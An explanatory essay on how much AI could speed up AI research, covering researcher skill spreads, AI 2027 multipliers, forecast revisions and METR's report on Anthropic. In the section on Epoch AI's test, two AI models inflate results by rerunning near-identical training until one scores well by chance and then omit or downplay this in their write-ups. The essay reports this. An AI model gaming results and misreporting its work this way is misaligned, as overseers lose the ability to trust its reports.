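The table below shows the progress multiplier for different spreads in skill if a company could raise its whole staff to the level of the best researcher in 1,000, with the same chips. The middle column assumes that skill multiplies the value of every experiment. The last column assumes that skill only makes researchers work faster, and sets *α* to 0.5 and *ρ* to −0.155.

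| Best in 1,000, as a multiple of the median | Multiplier if skill multiplies experiments | Multiplier if skill only speeds up work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (AI Futures Model) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 6.25 (eight insiders' answer, treated as taste) | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 58 (US professors, after controls) | 24 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 (hypothetical) | 118 | 7.1 |

Even the very wide spread in the last row wouldn't make a company 10,000 times as fast. On a lognormal curve that wide, a few people already do most of the work, so the average is 85 times the median. If all the extra skill went into faster work, the shortage of chips would reduce the gain to about sevenfold.

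The figure of 6.25 includes faster coding. The insiders' figure for better choices of experiments alone was 3.25, which suggests that the second row overstates the effect of taste. That figure is close to the 3.7 in the AI Futures Model, but this is only weak support for 3.7, since Kokotajlo and Lifland ran that survey and also worked on the model.

The strongest argument for using the professors' figure is that their productivity, like taste in the AI Futures Model, multiplies what they get from the same resources. If researchers at AI companies differed as much, a staff of the very best would get 24 times as much from the same resources as an ordinary staff, and companies would be right to pay almost anything for them.

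But the professors' figure includes advantages that would not multiply the value of a company's chips. Someone who writes or codes quickly gets more done each hour, but at an AI company the shortage of compute soon limits this advantage. Professors also differ in equipment, assistants and contacts, much of which colleagues at a company share. Using the earlier range of 9 to 36 for the best researcher in 1,000 at a selective company would reduce the multiplier from 24 to between 7 and 18, before removing any of these other advantages.

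The *Q* of long-serving physicists is a closer match to taste, because it measures the success of each paper, just as taste measures the value of each experiment. The best physicist in 1,000 had about four times the median *Q*. Citations are an imperfect measure, and including physicists who left the field early might have widened the spread. Still, this estimate is almost the same as the one a group of AI forecasters reached by a different method, and it is far closer to 3.7 than to 58.

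## What follows if AI systems match or pass the best researchers

A company that trained an AI system to match its best researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed, so top researchers would no longer be scarce. The wider the gap between its median and best researchers, the more the company would gain from having the best judgement in all its research, which is why people who forecast AI progress want to know how wide that gap is.

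### From the best researcher to 26 times the speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated this gain for *AI 2027* in April 2025. Their "superhuman AI researcher" does the best human researcher's job 30 times as fast, and the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. To estimate the progress multiplier, they started with an ordinary company and changed one thing at a time.

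The first change makes every researcher 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays the same, so researchers have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that losing 90% of their compute would slow them to 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because they thought researchers at the leading companies depend more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers would then work about 7 times as fast as before (30 × 22%). The formula they give comes to 26%, which would make the speedup nearly 8. The poll's original 60% would have given 14.

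The second change adds 30 times as many workers. They can stop uninformative experiments early and put far more thought into each design, but they share the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed what these workers could do and settled on a factor of 3. Raising everyone to the level of the company's best researcher adds another 2.5, the square root of the 6.25 from their survey. Finally, the copies may all have the same blind spots. For this, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by something between 0.25 and 0.95, which they call a wild guess. With a middle value of 0.5, the multiplier is

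7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

and their 90% range is 8 to 139.

The table changes only the factor for raising everyone to the level of the best researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for this factor is 1.25 to 5. The last two rows use the previous section's multipliers for a staff consisting only of the best researchers.

| Gain from raising everyone to the best level | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|
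| 1 (researchers don't differ at all) | 10 |
| 1.25 | 13 |
| 2.5 | 26 |
| 5 | 52 |
| 24 (researchers differ as much as US professors) | 250 |
| 118 (the best in 1,000 is 10,000x) | 1,200 |

Speed and numbers alone would make progress about ten times as fast, even if all researchers were equally good. Copying the best researcher would add little to this, because the gain of 2.5 times would be multiplied by 0.5 for the copies' shared blind spots, leaving only 1.25. If the loss of diversity lowered that 0.5 to 0.25, a company would do better with AI versions of its whole varied staff than with copies of its best researcher. So the *AI 2027* forecast doesn't depend on 10x or 10,000x researchers, although they would make it much more extreme.

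Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried two other methods. In one, they listed the ways such a system could help, guessed a factor for each, and got 417, which they thought was too high. In the other, they started from the fivefold speed-up that five company employees had estimated from 30 fast copies of every colleague. They doubled it because the question had been about all AI progress, and only about half of that comes from methods. Multiplying by the same 2.5 then gave 24, and they chose 25 as their forecast.

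The agreement between 26 and 24 is less reassuring than it looks, because both figures include the same factor of 2.5. Those employees' estimates of the separate causes typically multiplied to 14, and using that number would have given about 70.

The AI Futures Project's later model gives a similar figure. With the formula from the previous section and *α* = 0.5, making coders 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous makes research 7.8 times as fast. Giving everyone the best taste multiplies that by 3.4, to about 27. Over the forecasters' range for *α*, the total runs from 5 to 36, not counting any loss of diversity. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both models, so the estimates aren't independent, but the results suggest that 25 is near the middle of the range their assumptions allow and 417 is far above it.

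### Past the top of the human range

The next milestone in *AI 2027* is a system whose lead over the best researcher is twice as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the best researcher's lead over the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap between the best and median researchers by taste alone, using the factor of 3.25 from their survey. Two gaps of that size multiply progress by 3.25², or about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250.

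They estimate that human researchers would need 19 years to build this system from the previous one. With a multiplier that climbs steadily from 25 to 250, it would take about three and a half months. Their 80% range runs from two weeks to 56 years.

The human gap of 3.25 comes from only eight people, and squaring it also squares any error. The two steps would multiply progress by 4 if the best researcher had twice as much taste as the median, and by 100 if the best had ten times as much.

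Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research taste could exceed the best human's, because the spread of human taste shows no sign of flattening at the top and it would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher were exactly at the limit. A thousand Earths would presumably contain someone better. This is a good argument that some room for improvement exists, but it gives little basis for estimating how much, and they call their own estimate highly speculative.

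In the AI Futures Project's later model, each standard deviation above the median researcher multiplies research taste by about 1.5, for people and AI systems alike. The best researcher in 1,000 is about three standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so a system nine standard deviations above would have 3.7³, or about 50 times.

One critic who reviewed the model had no idea whether such a system would find ideas 50 times as good. The developers replied that the model caps taste, so the steps shrink as AI nears the cap, and that equal steps fit their survey of twelve people. But that survey only covered the human range. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion is at least nine standard deviations above average, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so no human example could settle the question. The answer also depends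 heavily on how much human researchers differ. If the best researcher in 1,000 were 58 times as good as the median, as among the professors, a system at nine standard deviations would be almost 200,000 times as good as the median.

### When taste improves taste

Better AI systems have better research taste, which in turn produces better AI systems. Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on *β*, the measure from the previous section of how fast ideas get harder to find, and on *m*, the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles.

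If a company's chips and coding labour stay fixed, its effective compute grows only through software efficiency, *S*, and taste grows in proportion to *S*^*m*. Putting this into the previous section's equation gives

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(*m* − *β*)

If *m* is larger than *β*, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. For example, if *β* = 1, *m* = 1.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the second takes 4.2 months and the third takes 3. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into less than 21 months, so in practice progress would keep accelerating until it hit physical limits. If *m* is 0.5 instead, the second doubling takes 8.5 months and the third takes a year.

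This is where the spread among human researchers affects the forecast most. With the best researcher in 1,000 at 3.7 times the median, each standard deviation of human ability adds 0.61 doublings of taste. If *β* is 1, AI has to gain more than 1.6 standard deviations for each doubling of effective compute to keep the loop accelerating. If the figure were 58 instead of 3.7, about half a standard deviation would be enough. Someone who thinks researchers differ very widely should therefore find a runaway process much more plausible.

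With Lifland's parameters from December 2025, the model gave a 38% chance that taste alone would sustain the loop. Many of the other simulated runs still reached superintelligence quickly. The median run took five years to reach it from the point when AI could do all the coding, though Lifland's own overall forecast was two years.

TasteVal allows a crude estimate of *m*. The leading models' efficiency on that test has doubled about four times a year. If effective compute has been growing 25-fold a year, it has doubled about 4.6 times a year, and *m* is about 0.9. If effective compute has recently been doubling twice as often, *m* is only about 0.4. Both estimates come from small problems with clear scores. *β* is no easier to measure.

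In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland described the whole loop with a single number, *r*, which is how many times the value of AI's research work doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Their case for *r* = 4 also rests on the spread among human researchers. They imagine that ten years of research effort produces an AI system as good as the median researcher, and five more years produces one as good as the best. The extra five years multiply total effort by 1.5 (0.58 doublings) and the value of the AI's work by about 5 (2.3 doublings), so *r* is about 4. If the best researcher were worth only 1.5 times the median one, the same reasoning would give an *r* of exactly 1. Tom Davidson, who builds similar models, had a best guess of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2.

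### Forecasts that moved away and came back

These forecasters have changed their dates several times. The table mixes dates for two milestones. The earlier is full automation of coding, when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The later is the superhuman AI researcher.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the *AI 2027* scenario, coding automated in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 |
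| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

The April 2026 dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By then, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace. Later data raised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, began to also consider how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and their dates moved only slightly.

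The November revision was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest reason was a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an eleven-week study of the company's internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways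 of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

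The 1.7 figure covers all progress, including progress from larger training runs. If better methods supply 56% of the growth in effective compute, as estimated earlier, and AI speeds up only that part, the progress multiplier for methods alone is about 2.25. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a progress multiplier of 5 from AI that codes as well as the best programmers, and 25 from AI that matches the best researchers.

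Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line gives a date between July and the end of 2027, and extending the speed-up that employees report gives mid-2028. They also looked at only the simulated runs of their own model in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, though it moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This last method is the least trustworthy, because if a model gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, the few runs that matched it may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues haven't established why the model failed.

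Others drew similar conclusions from the same report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Such tasks can make AI look more capable than it is in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as suggested by benchmark scores, with the length that OpenAI and Google see in their own work.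 The benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects more specifically that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute, which Tadepalli considers very likely. Doubling experiment compute relative to the old trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

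Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that employees report, which reached 12x in informal polls at Anthropic in October. Even a 7x speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

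Asking people what they would trade is better than asking them for a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would lose. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the answers leave out any help that AI was already giving by then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomised experiment, points to a larger gain between models. Participants spent up to eight hours making a training program run faster. Those who worked with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. This was one well-defined optimisation task, the kind on which AI helps most.

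### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can replace the best human researchers, rather than just speed them up. Epoch AI chose a recent method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, then asked two AI models that had never seen the method to invent something equally good. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

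Neither model's method came close to the human one. On a generous reading, the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. It also seems to be copied from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. On TasteVal, the strongest human experts also repeated runs, but they did so to find out how much of a result was due to chance.

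Sol was 59% as efficient as the best human attempts on TasteVal, where participants could do well by combining known techniques. Its much weaker result here suggests that skill at making improvements with known methods doesn't fully carry over to inventing new ones. If a few inventions like the transformer produce most of the progress, skill at inventing methods matters more.

The test is hard on the models in one respect, though, because Epoch AI picked a method that had worked well enough to publish. No human researcher attempted the same task with the same 3,000 hours, and most would probably have failed too. We can therefore conclude that these models fall short of a successful human invention, but we can't tell whether they fall short of the median researcher.

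Newer models can't be tested in quite the same way, because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the paper's method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after some bad results. Even with the idea, neither matched the original, so carrying it out still seems to be part of the difficulty. The newest models also fall short in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work.

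### Waiting, harder ideas and shared blind spots

Sceptics often argue that AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of research time, research can't become more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit applies only if the company keeps running the same experiments. A system with much better taste would learn more from each experiment, even if each took as long as before.

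That is right in principle, but the gain depends on how much taste can improve. If waiting limits the speed-up to 10 times and perfect copies of the best researcher make experiments 3.4 times as valuable, the combined limit is 34 times. Better taste also can't shorten a large experiment. If each test of an idea takes two months, a company can run only six in a row each year, however fast its AI thinks between them. The AI Futures Project accepted a version of this point in August 2026, when it changed its model to account for the training a company must do before it benefits from better software. The change lowered the model's estimate of how likely very fast progress is.

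Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic rules out the strictest views of how much compute limits research. In the previous section's example with *ρ* = −1, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of research, and a multiplier of 2.25 would exceed that. The argument is weaker if extra experiment compute caused much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli believes. Davidson still thinks compute shortages may start to matter later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

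A second objection is that ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Barnett think *r* is probably near or below 1, counting the need for experiments and data. Even if *r* started above 1, they expect it would soon fall, leaving less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that such estimates look only at how much less compute new methods need to reproduce old results, and miss abilities that the old methods might never have reached with any amount of compute. Both sides are extrapolating. The 19 years that Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for the step beyond the best researcher already account for ideas getting harder to find, but if the true figure were 190 years, the same step would take three years instead of three and a half months.

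The third objection, that copies share blind spots, is the one most closely tied to star researchers. A thousand copies would tend to overlook the same mistake, even when reviewing each other's work, whereas a human star has colleagues who notice different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly address this by defining their superhuman AI researcher to have enough range to match other top researchers with complementary skills. A company could also train several different systems, although it would have to divide its training compute among them. This may help less than hoped, since the two models in Epoch AI's test came from rival companies and both took the same shortcut.

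If a company can't trust its AI researchers' reports, people have to check them, and this could become the tightest limit on progress. If the company had 30 AI researchers for every human one, and each worked 30 times as fast, they would do 900 times as much work as the human staff. Even if checking a result took people only 1% as long as producing it, the company would need nine times its current human staff to do the checking. AI systems could do most of the checking, but only if their blind spots differed from those of the systems they were checking.

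Tadepalli questions a different step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Progress in other fields may depend on data that a company has to collect in the outside world. Even a thousand copies of the best human AI researcher, for example, would need a clinical trial to learn how a new drug affects patients. METR's report doesn't help estimate how long collecting such data would take. Lifland and colleagues treat the step as one more research problem, which a fast enough AI researcher would solve.
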